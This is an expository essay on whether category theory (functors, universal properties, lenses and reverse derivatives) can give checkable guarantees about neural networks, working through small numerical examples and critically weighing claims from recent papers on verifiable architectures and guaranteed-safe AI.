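# Can category-theoretic specifications make learned systems more checkable?

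## What is claimed, and the mathematics it uses

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that describes things by the maps between them and how those maps combine. It began in algebraic topology, and researchers have since applied it to databases, quantum mechanics and programming languages. More recently, a growing number have applied it to neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets from data. The usual motive, given in Crescenzi's *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (2024), is that engineers find good network designs largely by trial and error, no general theory explains the ones that work, and a common mathematical language might help.

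Some of this work aims only to describe networks better. Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues (2024), in *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*, observe that people specify networks either from the top down, by the constraints a network should satisfy, or from the bottom up, by the operations it performs, and propose category theory as one language for both. Other researchers make stronger claims. Nye (2025), in *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures*, describes a construction that makes logical violations "mathematically impossible". Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, proves properties of a network before training it, and the proofs are meant to hold whatever weights training produces. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, guesses that the British research agency ARIA pays category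 theorists to work on its Safeguarded AI programme because software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify formally.

Suppose an auditor receives a learned system and a description of it in terms of composition laws and universal properties. The truth of the stronger claims depends on whether the auditor can use that description to establish anything that would be impossible, or take more work, with an ordinary one.

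### What counts as checking

A check needs a property, a model of the system, a certificate and a checker. For example, a very small network might receive a number x, compute y = max(0, 2x − 1) and return 3y + 0.5. The claimed property is that the output is never more than 4. The model is the network's formula plus an assumption about the inputs, say that x lies between 0 and 1. The certificate is a chain of inequalities: x is at most 1, so 2x − 1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1, so the output is at most 3.5. The checker is whatever confirms each step, and a few lines of code would do.

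Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same arrangement for advanced AI. The property is a safety specification, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier supplies a proof certificate that others can audit. They want this because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of release.

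The arrangement is attractive because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. *Provably safe systems* (2023) suggests that a powerful AI could search for the proof and a verifier of a few hundred human-written lines could check it, so people would need to understand only the specification and the verifier. However, someone must also trust the model. If a faulty sensor gives the small network an input of x = 1.2, the output is 4.7, but the certificate is still valid because it covers only inputs up to 1.

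### Four things a guarantee can be about

People often use "a guarantee about a neural network" to mean quite different things, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from switching between these meanings.

A guarantee can be about the training procedure. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. *Category-Theoretical and Topos-Theoretical Frameworks in Machine Learning* (Jia, Peng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reverse chain rule in categorical form, which builds the backward pass of a composite from the backward passes of its parts. In the small network at x = 1, a change in the first weight (the 2) moves y at rate 1, and the second layer multiplies a change in y by 3, so that weight moves the output at rate 3. The rule guarantees that the procedure computes the right gradient, but it doesn't guarantee where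 training ends up.

A guarantee can be about a network's architecture, meaning its fixed form before the weights are chosen. For example, if a layer takes two pixel values (x₁, x₂) to (ax₁ + bx₂, bx₁ + ax₂), swapping the inputs swaps the outputs for every choice of a and b, so retraining cannot break this property. This is a case of equivariance, which means that transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output. Gavranović and colleagues use equivariance as their leading example.

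A guarantee can be about the trained weights, as the bound of 3.5 above is. If retraining changes the 3 to a 5, the bound becomes 5.5 and the claim about 4 is false. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the best-known practical case, adversarial robustness, which requires a classifier to return the same answer for every perturbation of a given input up to some size. For the most popular architectures and properties, complete decision procedures must solve an NP-complete problem, and networks with more than a few million neurons are still hard to verify in practice.

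Finally, a guarantee can be about the whole deployed system: the network, the software around it and the physical process it controls. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives a narrower specification that the network must meet. A specialised solver handles the proof for the network, and a theorem prover handles the rest. For example, the safety property might be that a vehicle never leaves its lane, however long it drives, and the network's specification might be a bound on its steering output.

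Sargsyan's main argument for the approach is that a proof about the architecture needs doing only once, at design time, whereas ordinary verification checks the trained weights and has to run again after every retraining. But a guarantee that holds for all weights also holds for the random weights a network has before training, so it cannot include anything the network needed training to achieve. For example, the two-pixel layer is equivariant even when a and b are both zero and it returns only zeros.

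### Categories and functors

A category consists of objects and maps between them. A map f from A to B and a map g from B to C have a composite g∘f from A to C. Every object has an identity map that changes nothing when composed with another map, and composition is associative: h∘(g∘f) = (h∘g)∘f. Sets and functions form a category. *Logic and Categories As Tools For Building Theories* (Abramsky, 2012) gives another example, in which the objects are the whole numbers, a map from n to m is a matrix of the matching size, and composition is matrix multiplication. Stacking two linear layers composes two maps in this category.

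These laws are weak. Associativity means that an engineer can merge layers one and two first, or layers two and three first, and get the same function. Every stack of functions has this property, whether or not it is safe. Showing that networks form a category therefore checks little more than that each layer's output type matches the next layer's input type.

A functor F maps one category to another, sending objects to objects and maps to maps, so that F(g∘f) = F(g)∘F(f) and identities go to identities. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) gives the example that matters most for checking, in which each program's meaning is the function it computes. If the meaning of "p, then q" is always the composite of the meanings of p and q, the assignment of meanings to programs is a functor, and a person can work out what a long program does from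 what its pieces do. An analysis with this property is called compositional.

Many useful analyses are not functors. One example is the steepest slope of a function, a standard measure of how much a network can magnify a small disturbance. Nonnegative numbers under multiplication form a category with a single object, but sending each function to its steepest slope does not give a functor into that category, because the slope of a composite can be smaller than the product of the slopes. For instance, f(x) = max(0, x) and g(x) = max(0, −x) each have steepest slope 1, but their composite g∘f is zero everywhere and has slope 0. Multiplying slopes layer by layer still gives a correct and useful upper limit, though it can be far above the true value. Whether a given analysis is a functor therefore has to be proved.

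### Working side by side

Networks also apply maps in parallel, so describing them requires a second way of combining maps. In a monoidal category, any two objects A and B have a combined object A ⊗ B, and any two maps f and g have a combined map f ⊗ g that applies f to the first part and g to the second. For ordinary functions, A ⊗ B is the set of pairs (a, b) with a in A and b in B.

String diagrams draw this. Each object is a wire and each map is a box with wires entering on the left and leaving on the right. Joining wires end to end composes maps in sequence, and placing one box above another runs them in parallel. The two operations obey the interchange law. Writing "f ; g" for "f, then g",

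(f₁ ⊗ f₂) ; (g₁ ⊗ g₂) = (f₁ ; g₁) ⊗ (f₂ ; g₂).

Suppose a vehicle has two cameras, each feeding a filter and then a small network. The left side of the equation describes running both filters and then both networks, while the right side describes each camera's filter followed by its network, with the two sequences side by side. Both sides have the same diagram. Piedeleu and Zanasi use the slogan "only the connectivity matters" to summarize the rules for redrawing such diagrams.

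Engineers have long drawn boxes and wires. String diagrams add an exact rule for when two drawings stand for the same thing, and a method for giving the drawings a meaning. Specifying what each kind of wire and box stands for also determines what every diagram made from them stands for, because exactly one functor that respects both kinds of composition extends those choices. This is the formal basis of the hope that people might certify components once and then assemble them freely. It applies only to properties that such a functor can assign to diagrams, and the steepest slope, as shown earlier, is not one of them.

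### Parametrised maps

A parametrised map adds weights to the maps described so far. A parametrised map from A to B is a pair (P, f), where P is the set of possible weights and f is a function from P × A to B. Nye's basic example is the linear layer, where each element of P is a matrix W paired with a vector b, and f((W, b), x) = Wx + b.

Given a second parametrised map (Q, g) from B to C, the composite has weights in P × Q and is the function

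h((p, q), a) = g(q, f(p, a)).

The small network from before illustrates the rule. Let the first layer be f((w, b), x) = max(0, wx + b) and the second g((v, c), y) = vy + c. Their composite, h(x) = v·max(0, wx + b) + c, has four weights. Setting w = 2, b = −1, v = 3 and c = 0.5 gives back the original network. With its weights left free, h is the architecture, and a particular choice of the four numbers gives a trained network. A guarantee for all weights is therefore a theorem about h at every point of P × Q, whereas a guarantee for trained weights concerns only one point.

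The theory also has maps between parametrised maps, known as reparametrisations, which express one set of weights in terms of another. Copying (w, b) into both layers turns h into w·max(0, wx + b) + b, a network whose two layers share their weights. The function doing the copying goes from the smaller set of weights to the larger one. (Nye describes weight sharing as going from the full set to the reduced one, which is backwards under Nye's own definition. Jia and colleagues define the direction the other way, and with their convention the phrase would be right.)

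Papers also differ in how they order a composite's weights. Nye and Sargsyan write them as P × Q, while Crescenzi and Jia and colleagues put Q first. The difference doesn't mislead readers, but it can cause errors in code. Suppose one program saves the four weights as the list 2, −1, 3, 0.5, and another, following the other convention, reads the first two numbers as belonging to the second layer. The second program computes 2·max(0, 3x + 0.5) − 1, which is 6 at x = 1, where the original network returns 3.5. Neither program raises an error because the sizes match.

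### Universal properties, and what the product pins down

A universal property describes an object by its maps to or from all other objects. The description fixes the object up to a unique isomorphism, meaning that exactly one reversible map compatible with the description relates any two objects that fit it. The standard first example is the product of two sets, which *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) uses to introduce the idea.

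A product of sets A and B is a set P with two functions, π₁ from P to A and π₂ from P to B, that meet one condition. For every set S and all functions f from S to A and g from S to B, exactly one function from S to P gives f when followed by π₁ and g when followed by π₂. The set of pairs A × B, with its usual projections, meets this condition, and the one function is s ↦ (f(s), g(s)).

Uniqueness means that two functions into a product are equal if their components are equal. Suppose a controller turns sensor readings into a pair, a steering angle and a braking force, and an engineer wants to replace program h with program k. If h and k give the same steering and the same braking on every reading, then both are functions into the product with the same two components. Exactly one such function exists, so h = k. The engineer therefore needs only two checks, one for steering and one for braking.

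The condition can also be used to test a construction, which is what Abramsky means by its "normative force". Suppose the controller's output record has a third field, a single bit, alongside the steering and the braking. The enlarged record still has functions to A and to B, but it is no longer a product of them, because many programs now share the same two components and differ only in the bit. "Exactly one" rules out extra content that doesn't appear in either component, which would matter to an auditor worried about a hidden channel.

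Two limits apply even here. First, the two components must agree on every reading, which ten thousand tests do not establish. The universal property splits one comparison into two but does not make either one finite. Second, the conclusion can fail for programs that make random choices, as many learned systems do when they sample their outputs. Suppose one program flips a coin and reports the result twice, while another flips two coins and reports both. Each component, taken alone, behaves identically in the two programs, but the first program always returns a matching pair and the second does so only half the time. Piedeleu and Zanasi describe a weaker setting that suits probabilistic processes, called Markov categories, in which one may always discard an output but may not freely copy a process.

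### What the product leaves open

A × B, B × A and any other set P that meets the condition are all products of A and B. If P₁ and P₂ are both products, the condition on P₂ gives a function α from P₁ to P₂ that preserves components, and the condition on P₁ gives a function β from P₂ to P₁ that does the same. The composite β∘α is then a component-preserving function from P₁ to itself. The identity is also such a function, and the condition on P₁ allows only one, so β∘α is the identity. The same argument shows that α∘β is the identity on P₂. So α is reversible, and it is the only component-preserving function from P₁ to P₂.

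Mathematicians usually treat objects related in this way as the same object, but they are not interchangeable in a program. If steering and braking are both floating-point numbers, a program written to take (steering, braking) will also accept (braking, steering) without raising an error. The universal property relates the two versions correctly only if the labels π₁ and π₂ stay attached to the data.

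Proof checkers are at least as strict about equality, and Buzzard (2024), in *Grothendieck's use of equality*, gives an example from the Lean theorem prover. Localisation enlarges a number system so that one can divide by chosen elements. Allowing division by f and then by g gives a result uniquely isomorphic to the one from allowing division by the product fg directly. In 2018 Chris Hughes proved a lemma in Lean about one explicit construction of the localisation. Buzzard could not apply it to the two-step version, because the two objects were isomorphic but not equal. He first worked around this with a long series of tedious lemmas. In 2019 Ramon Fernández Mir fixed the problem more cleanly by reproving the lemma from a description of localisations that, unlike the textbook universal property, does not quantify over all possible rings. Buzzard thinks mathematicians' habit of treating such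 isomorphic objects as equal is useful and hides no errors in this area. But a machine must be able to accept a certificate, and the universal property alone was an awkward basis for one here.

The specification also leaves open how much computation a program needs. Let g be a long computation whose result a later step needs twice. One program computes g(x) once and copies the answer, and another copies x and runs g on each copy. Piedeleu and Zanasi point out that in categories with products of this kind (cartesian categories) the two programs are always equal, so two controllers can be proved to be the same map even if one is far too slow to drive a car. Other categories distinguish the two programs but lack the convenient laws of the product.

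The equations don't cover numerical error either. They describe exact functions, and computer arithmetic satisfies them only approximately. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, so even associativity of addition fails in the last digit. The equations also don't cover whether a system serves its purpose, since a controller that steers into a wall is still a valid function into A × B.

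### The argument in five premises

The case for guarantees from category theory runs through five claims. Its advocates rarely list them together.

1. People can write the behaviour they want as equations or as a universal property.
2. Engineers can build a network that satisfies those equations for all weights.
3. The property survives implementation and training.
4. The property matters for safety.
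5. Category theory achieves this where plainer mathematics would not, or would only at greater cost.

Much of the behaviour wanted from learned systems has no agreed formal statement. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that correctness is often easy to define for a program (for example, it terminates or never deadlocks) but may be unclear for a network. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is hard to formalise and warn of a substantial gap between what people specify and what they intend. Sargsyan grants that the method cannot yet construct networks for natural language because it lacks a suitable formal account of how sentences combine. But *Provably safe systems* argues that easily specified properties, in cybersecurity for instance, would already be very valuable. The premise therefore has to be judged task by task. It fails for a task if someone can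 show an acceptable system and an unacceptable one that both satisfy all the proposed equations, and nobody can write a further equation that separates them.

In some cases it is easy to build a network that satisfies the equations for all weights. Sargsyan's network reads a word such as "aab" and draws a path, with each letter standing for one trip around a loop. Each letter has its own small network, and the program joins the resulting pieces end to end, so the output for two joined words is the two words' outputs joined, whatever the weights. Nye's logical networks are a less clear case, because they replace AND, OR and NOT with smooth approximations governed by a number β and match the truth tables only as β grows without limit. At β = 10, the AND of two true inputs is about 0.993.

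A single choice of weights that breaks the equation refutes this second premise for a given architecture, and an impossibility theorem refutes it for a whole class. Sargsyan offers such a theorem against softmax attention, the mechanism by which each position in a typical language model draws on all the others. According to the theorem, no weights let attention both respect joining and treat equivalent words alike. This is too strong as stated, because if the matrix that carries information between positions is set to zero, along with the rest of the output, the network returns the same trivial path for every word, which satisfies both demands. Sargsyan has machine-checked the abstract contradiction between joining and mixing, but not the step from softmax to mixing, which fails when the matrix is zero. The theorem also requires attention to give exactly equal outputs for equivalent words,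 whereas Sargsyan's own design has to match them only up to a continuous deformation.

A property that holds on paper can fail because of how a system is implemented or trained. Nye's axioms turn into constraints on the weights. An ordinary training step can violate them, and penalizing violations doesn't guarantee that they hold, so Nye calls for a special form of gradient descent that keeps the weights on the permitted surface. Sargsyan's equation needs no special training method, but the experiments resample every output to 64 points. Joining the outputs for two words gives 128 points, while the output for the joined word has 64. The equation therefore holds for an intermediate list but not, strictly, for what the program returns. Sargsyan predicts that the error per piece stays constant as words get longer. In the test with two circles, it rose from 0.002 for two-letter words to 0.054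 for ten-letter words, still far below the alternatives. Resampling may be part of the reason for the rise, since each piece of a ten-letter path keeps only about six points. Refuting the third premise in a particular case requires an input on which the running code departs from the equation by more than the stated tolerance.

The technical papers discuss relevance to safety less than any other premise. As the example with zero weights showed, a network can satisfy equivariance and respect for joining without having learned anything, so neither property is enough for safety on its own. They could still be necessary parts of a larger safety case. The approach in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* would settle whether they are necessary for a given system, because it derives the network's specification from the safety of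 the whole system. If the derivation never uses the categorical property, the property adds nothing to the safety argument for that system. It also adds nothing if a hazard analysis finds that every plausible accident happens while the property holds. Few derivations of this kind exist. The paper identifies only one earlier attempt, by Teuber and colleagues, who combined the parts of their proof by hand.

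Even if all four earlier premises are true, the benefit could come from something other than category theory. Many people want to build systems from verified parts, and doing so doesn't require functors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the idea among its routes to guaranteed safety. Gavranović and colleagues give a specific reason for using category theory. The established theory of equivariant networks rests on groups, whose operations are all reversible, but many algorithms destroy information as they run (a path-finding routine discards the routes it rejects), so a theory that covers them has to go beyond groups. However, Sargsyan's central positive proof is an induction on the length of a word that uses the associativity of joining lists, and a programmer could state and prove the result without knowing what a monoidal functor is.

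The fair way to test the fifth premise is to take each guarantee reached through category theory and look for an ordinary proof that is at least as short, as general and as easy for a machine to check. If every guarantee turns out to have such a proof, the premise is false. The premise would gain real support if specialists in ordinary verification had looked for one of these guarantees and missed it, or if one categorical proof replaced a dozen separate ones.

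## Learning algorithms as parts that compose

Much of the categorical work on training builds on one result about gradient descent. In *Backprop as Functor*, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2017) first ask whether an engineer can join an algorithm that learns functions from A to B with one that learns functions from B to C to get an algorithm that learns functions from A to C.

The functions join easily as parametrised maps, but training them together is harder. A training example for the joined system is a pair (a, c) of an input and the desired final output. The second algorithm can train on (b, c), where b is the first algorithm's output. But the first algorithm needs a pair (a, b′), where b′ is the output it should have produced, and the example doesn't include b′. Fong and colleagues solve this by making the second algorithm supply b′.

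### Learners and requests

A learner from A to B is a set P of parameters (the weights) with three functions:

- implement, I: P × A → B, which computes the output;
- update, U: P × A × B → P, which takes the current weights, an input and the wanted output, and returns new weights;
- request, r: P × A × B → A, which takes the same three things and returns a value to use as a target for whatever produced the input.

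Now let (P, I, U, r) be a learner from A to B and (Q, J, V, s) a learner from B to C, with current weights p and q and a training example (a, c). The first learner computes b = I(p, a). The second updates itself on the pair (b, c) and sends back the request b′ = s(q, b, c). The first then updates itself on (a, b′), exactly as if a teacher had supplied b′, and makes a request of its own to anything further upstream. In symbols, the composite has

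- output J(q, b);
- new weights (U(p, a, b′), V(q, b, c));
- request r(p, a, b′).

In slides for a later talk, Fong, Spivak and Tuyéras (2018) summarize this as "composition creates local training data". The request function is essential because, as Spivak (2021) points out in *Learners' Languages*, the implement and update functions alone do not give an associative way to compose the updates.

Learners form a category called Learn, whose objects are sets, and they can also run side by side. The definition of a learner doesn't require its three functions to involve derivatives or meet any other condition, so it allows even an update that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras* (2025) reuses the definition for reinforcement learning and interprets the request as the backup step of temporal-difference learning, which revises one estimate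 of future reward using a later one.

### The theorem and its conditions

Gradient descent is one way to fill in the update and the request. Fix a step size ε > 0 and an error function e(x, y) that compares one output number x with its target y. Let E(p, a, b) be the sum of these errors over all the output numbers. Then set

U(p, a, b) = p − ε∇ₚE(p, a, b)

r(p, a, b) = fₐ(∇ₐE(p, a, b)),

where ∇ₚE lists how fast the error changes with each weight and ∇ₐE how fast it changes with each input number.

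The function fₐ converts a rate of change into a target. The second learner can compute how fast the error changes with the middle value b, but the first learner accepts only a target. So the second learner has to find a target b′ that would give the first learner's own error the same rate of change at b. This means solving ∂e/∂x(b, b′) = g for b′, where g is the rate of change to be passed back, and fₐ does this one coordinate at a time. The equation has exactly one solution for every g if, for each fixed x, the function taking y to ∂e/∂x(x, y) is invertible on the real numbers. The theorem assumes this, along with the fixed step size and differentiable maps.

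Under these conditions, Fong and colleagues prove that the assignment is a functor from differentiable parametrised maps to learners, and that it preserves both sequential and parallel composition. An engineer can therefore turn each layer into a learner and compose the learners, or compose the layers and turn the whole network into one learner, and get the same updates and requests. The proof is essentially the chain rule, and it holds for any differentiable parametrised map and any way of dividing the network into pieces.

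Squared error, ½(x − y)², meets the condition. Its derivative is x − y, and the request simplifies to a − ∇ₐE. Several common losses fail:

- Absolute error, |x − y|, has slope 1 or −1 wherever it has a slope at all, so no target can stand for a rate of change of 3.
- Huber loss, which is squared near the target and linear further away, has a slope that never exceeds a fixed bound.
- Binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification, has no derivative at outputs of exactly 0 or 1. Fong and colleagues show that requests still make sense if the values stay strictly between the two.

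Backpropagation still works for these losses wherever they have a gradient. The original paper needed the invertibility condition because it made every message between layers take the form of a training target. In *Categorical Foundations of Gradient-Based Learning*, Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues (2021) object that the paper never justified the condition and that machine learning practice has no such constraint. They remove it by treating the loss as a separate component and passing back the rate of change itself, using an axiomatic account of derivatives called reverse derivative categories.

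### Two layers by hand

Let the first layer be I(p, a) = pa and the second be J(q, b) = qb, with parameters p = 2 and q = 3. The input is a = 1, the target is 5 and the step size is 0.1. The first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 6, so the loss, which is half the squared error, is ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5.

The second learner has input 2, output 6 and target 5. Its weight moves to 3 − 0.1 × 2 × (6 − 5) = 2.8, and it requests 2 − 3 × (6 − 5) = −1. The first learner now has input 1, output 2 and target −1, so its weight moves to 2 − 0.1 × 1 × (2 − (−1)) = 1.7.

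The gradient of the whole network gives the same answer. The loss is ½(qpa − 5)², and its derivative is (6 − 5) × 3 × 1 = 3 with respect to p and (6 − 5) × 2 × 1 = 2 with respect to q. A step size of 0.1 therefore takes p to 1.7 and q to 2.8. The new output is 4.76, and the loss falls to about 0.029.

With a step size of 1, the request is still −1, because it doesn't depend on the step size. But q moves to 3 − 2 = 1 and p to 2 − 3 = −1, so the network outputs −1 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 18. The gradient of the whole network again gives exactly these weights, so the theorem still holds even though training has made the network much worse.

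A request is better understood as an encoding of a gradient. Fong and colleagues interpret it as a corrected input that would reduce the error if the learner received it instead, but for the second layer in the example, this is right only when q is nonzero and lies between −√2 and √2. Feeding −1 to that layer at its current weight gives −3, and the loss becomes 32.

The theorem holds even for error functions that don't measure error. Fong and colleagues mention e(x, y) = xy, which meets the invertibility condition because its derivative in x is y. With a target of 5, this "error" is five times the output, so it has no minimum, and gradient descent pushes the output down past the target even though the local updates still compose correctly.

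So the theorem is about how updates are assembled, not about convergence, generalisation or what the network learns. Fong and colleagues state explicitly that they don't require learners to converge. The equation doesn't address generalisation either, since it concerns one training example at a time and holds even if all the labels were assigned at random.

The same bookkeeping covers networks that branch. If a node copies a value a₁ to two places, and the requests that come back are a₂ and a₃, the node's request under squared error is a₂ + a₃ − a₁. Suppose the value is 2 and the requests are −1 and 1, which encode rates of change of 3 and 1. The node's request is then −1 + 1 − 2 = −2, which encodes a rate of 4, the sum of the two. A weight shared between layers gets the right update in the same way.

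### When two learners count as the same

Cruttwell and colleagues identified a flaw, which they described as small, in the theorem as first published. Fong and colleagues treat two parametrised maps as equal if an invertible, differentiable relabelling of the weights turns one into the other, but gradient descent can update two such maps differently.

The first layer of the example shows why. It can be written as (p′/2)a instead of pa, where p′ = 2p. Both versions can express the same functions, and p = 2 corresponds to p′ = 4. With the target of −1 and a step of 0.1, the original version's multiplier moves to 1.7. In the rewritten version, the error changes with p′ at rate 1.5, so p′ moves to 3.85 and the multiplier becomes 1.925. The supposed functor therefore sends one map to two different learners. Cruttwell and colleagues fix this by recording a change of parameters as a map between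 parametrised maps rather than as an equality. The calculation showing that local updates compose is sound as long as each layer keeps a definite choice of weights.

The flaw looks small, but it matters to an auditor. A description of an architecture up to an invertible change of weights determines which functions the network can compute, but not how training will move among them.

Equality between learners raises a similar problem. Under the original definition, two learners are equal only if a one-to-one relabelling of their parameters makes all three of their functions match. Riley (2025), in *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed*, proposes a looser rule because it reveals a symmetry between the forward and backward passes. Under this rule, a learner equals a version of itself that runs one training example behind. The delayed version stores the latest example among its parameters and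 applies the pending update whenever it computes an output, so its outputs are the same. But an auditor checking that a system retains no raw training data could not use this equality, because it treats a system that retains some as equal to one that may not.

Riley also wants string diagrams in which wires can bend back on themselves. Straightening a bent wire leaves a one-step delay in the learner, so Riley obtains the full set of diagram rules only by declaring the delayed and undelayed versions equal. This is reasonable mathematically, but a one-step delay can matter a lot in a controller.

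### Lenses and their laws

The request function makes a learner resemble a lens, a structure that database researchers use to keep a record and a view of it consistent. A lens from A to B has a function get: A → B, which reads the view from the record, and a function put: B × A → A, which takes a new view and the old record and returns an updated record. For example, if a staff record holds a name and a salary and the view shows only the name, get reads the name and put replaces the name without changing the salary.

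A learner with one possible parameter value is a lens whose get is the implement function and whose put is the request function. *Dioptics* (Dalrymple, 2019) describes a general learner as a family of lenses, one for each parameter value, together with an update function. *Lenses and Learners* (Fong and Johnson, 2019) proves that every learner can be repackaged as a symmetric lens, which connects two systems that each hold information the other lacks. This repackaging preserves sequential and parallel composition.

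Database lenses usually obey two laws. GetPut requires that writing back an unchanged view changes nothing: put(get(a), a) = a. PutGet requires that a view, once written, reads back correctly: get(put(b, a)) = b. Fong and Johnson translate both into laws for learners:

- From GetPut: if b = I(p, a), then U(p, a, b) = p and r(p, a, b) = a.
- From PutGet: I(U(p, a, b), r(p, a, b)) = b.

Under the first law, a learner that already gives the right answer on an example keeps its weights unchanged and requests no change to its input. Gradient learners with squared error obey this law because the gradient is zero when the error is zero. A composite of two learners that obey the law also obeys it. If the composite's output is already right, the second learner keeps its weights and requests the value b it received, so the first learner has nothing to change either. This is a modest modular guarantee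 about training, but some common additions to gradient descent break it. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step even when the answer is right, and momentum keeps moving them in the direction of earlier steps.

Learners generally break the second law. In the example with step size 0.1, the composite's requested input is 1 − 2 × 3 = −5. With the updated weights, this input gives 2.8 × 1.7 × (−5) = −23.8, while the target is 5. Fong and Johnson consider the law too strong for networks that learn in small steps. They also warn that "well-behaved", the usual name for lenses that satisfy both laws, is a technical term, and that breaking a law may be desirable.

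Obeying both laws also wouldn't make something a good learner. A layer that always returns 2a, never updates and requests b/2 obeys both but learns nothing. If b = 2a, it requests a, so the first law holds. The requested input b/2 gives an output of b, so the second holds too. Fong and Johnson hope that laws of this kind could help people design learning algorithms they can reason about, but someone would first have to find laws that exclude this layer.

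### A language for specifying learners

Spivak goes further and supplies a general logic for stating properties of learners. He treats a learner as a machine whose state is its current weights. At each step, the machine outputs its current implement and request functions, receives a training pair (a, b) and moves to a new state. Its possible futures form a tree, with a branch at each step for every possible training pair.

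Machines of this kind form a topos, a category with enough structure to have its own logic. A proposition in this logic is a set of trees. If a tree belongs to the set, so must every tree reached by following one of its branches, which means that a property that holds now must still hold after any further training example. "The weight never exceeds 10" meets this condition, provided that the displayed functions reveal the weight. "The weight exceeds 10 at least once" fails it, because the weight could exceed 10 today and never again, which would make the statement false from tomorrow onward. Spivak's main example is the proposition that a learner follows gradient descent, which specifies the functions the learner may display and how each training pair must change them.

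This comes closer than the backpropagation theorem to the kind of specification an auditor wants, because it can describe behaviour over a whole course of training. However, it's a language for stating properties, and Spivak gives no procedure for checking whether a particular learner has a given property. A property must also hold for every possible sequence of training pairs, including absurd ones, whereas engineers usually want good behaviour on the data they expect. Spivak lists a richer vocabulary for such propositions as future work.

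### What this supports

The theorem supports the second of the five premises set out earlier, but only for the training procedure, not for the network's behaviour. The equation between local and global updates holds for all weights. The theorem also supports the first premise in one clear case, since people can write "computes the gradient of the whole network" as an equation. It gives little support to the other three. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, none of these papers derives a safety property from the theorem, and anyone who knows the chain rule can check the same updates without functors, though whether the categorical version is only a redescription is a wider question.

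Defenders reply that modular correctness was always the aim. In the abstract of a talk on the work, Spivak, Fong and Tuyéras (2018) call it "algebraic, not algorithmic" and say it offers no immediate insight into making networks faster or more accurate. They wanted to describe the structure of the subject as a starting point for further study. Cruttwell and colleagues put more emphasis on the practical benefit of analysing a complicated learning process through smaller parts and replacing one part without redesigning the rest.

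I think that reply is fair, and the two-layer example shows why modular correctness is worth having.

Suppose an engineer writes the second layer and mistakenly halves the gradient in its request, so that it sends back 0.5 instead of −1. The first weight then moves to 1.85, the network outputs 5.18 and the loss falls to about 0.016, which is lower than the 0.029 the correct update gives. Somebody watching the loss would see nothing wrong, but comparing the layer's request with the formula exposes the mistake. If every layer passes this comparison, the theorem guarantees the correct gradient for any network built from them, and nobody needs to repeat the comparison after rearranging the layers or retraining the weights.

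## Gradient descent derived from axioms

Comparing each layer with its formula works only if the formula is right. *Reverse derivative categories* (Cockett, Cruttwell and colleagues, 2019) states the equations that any such formula must satisfy, without assuming that the values are real numbers. *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (Cruttwell, Gavranović and colleagues, 2024) builds complete training procedures on those equations and obtains gradient descent and several of its variants as special cases. This is the framework mentioned earlier that sends rates of change between layers instead of targets.

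### What a gradient must satisfy

A reverse derivative is defined on a category that has products and in which two maps between the same objects can be added. It assigns to each map f from A to B a map R[f] from A × B to A. R[f] takes a pair (a, d), where a is the input to f and d is the rate at which some later quantity, such as the loss, changes with the output of f. It returns the rate at which that quantity changes with a. For f(x) = x², R[f](x, d) = 2xd.

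The category is a Cartesian reverse differential category if R obeys seven axioms:

1. The reverse derivative of a sum of maps is the sum of their reverse derivatives, and that of the zero map is zero.
2. Adding two rates and then applying R[f] gives the same result as applying R[f] to each and then adding.
3. The identity map returns d unchanged. A projection returns d for the component it selects and zero for the other.
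4. When two maps read the same input, the rates they send back add up.
5. Composites obey the reverse chain rule, given below.
6. R[f] is linear in d, in a sense that involves differentiating it again.
7. Mixed second derivatives don't depend on the order of differentiation.

Writing "f ; g" for "f, then g" as before, the reverse chain rule is

R[f ; g](a, c) = R[f](a, R[g](f(a), c)).

The rate c passes back through g first, evaluated at g's input f(a), and the result then passes back through f. For example, a program can square x by copying it and multiplying the copies. Multiplication has R[×]((x, y), d) = (yd, xd). Both inputs here are x, so it sends back xd for each copy, and by axioms 3 and 4 the reverse derivative of copying adds these to give 2xd. Given the derivatives of the primitive operations, axioms 3 to 5 determine the derivative of everything built from them.

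Axioms 6 and 7 concern second derivatives. Cruttwell and colleagues and *Fundamental Components of Deep Learning* (2024) note that ordinary supervised learning doesn't need them, though training methods that use second derivatives might.

For smooth functions, the reverse derivative R[f](x, d) multiplies d by the transpose of the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. Jia and colleagues present it as roughly the change in input that would change the output by d, but a transpose is usually not an inverse. For f(x) = 3x, raising the output by 1 takes a change of ⅓ in the input, while R[f](x, 1) is 3.

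### A training step made of lenses

The reverse chain rule has the same shape as the rule for composing lenses, so the pair (f, R[f]) is a lens, and sending f to this pair is a functor. Adding weights gives a parametric lens, with a forward map P × A → B and a backward map P × A × B′ → P′ × A′. The primes mark changes, as opposed to values. Cruttwell and colleagues describe each part of training this way:

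- The model is a parametrised map f together with R[f].
- The loss is a parametrised map whose parameter is the correct answer.
- The learning rate closes off the loss's output and sends a number back, usually a constant −ε.
- The optimiser sits on the weights. Its forward part chooses the weights for the model to use, and its backward part turns a proposed change into new weights. It can also carry a state from step to step.

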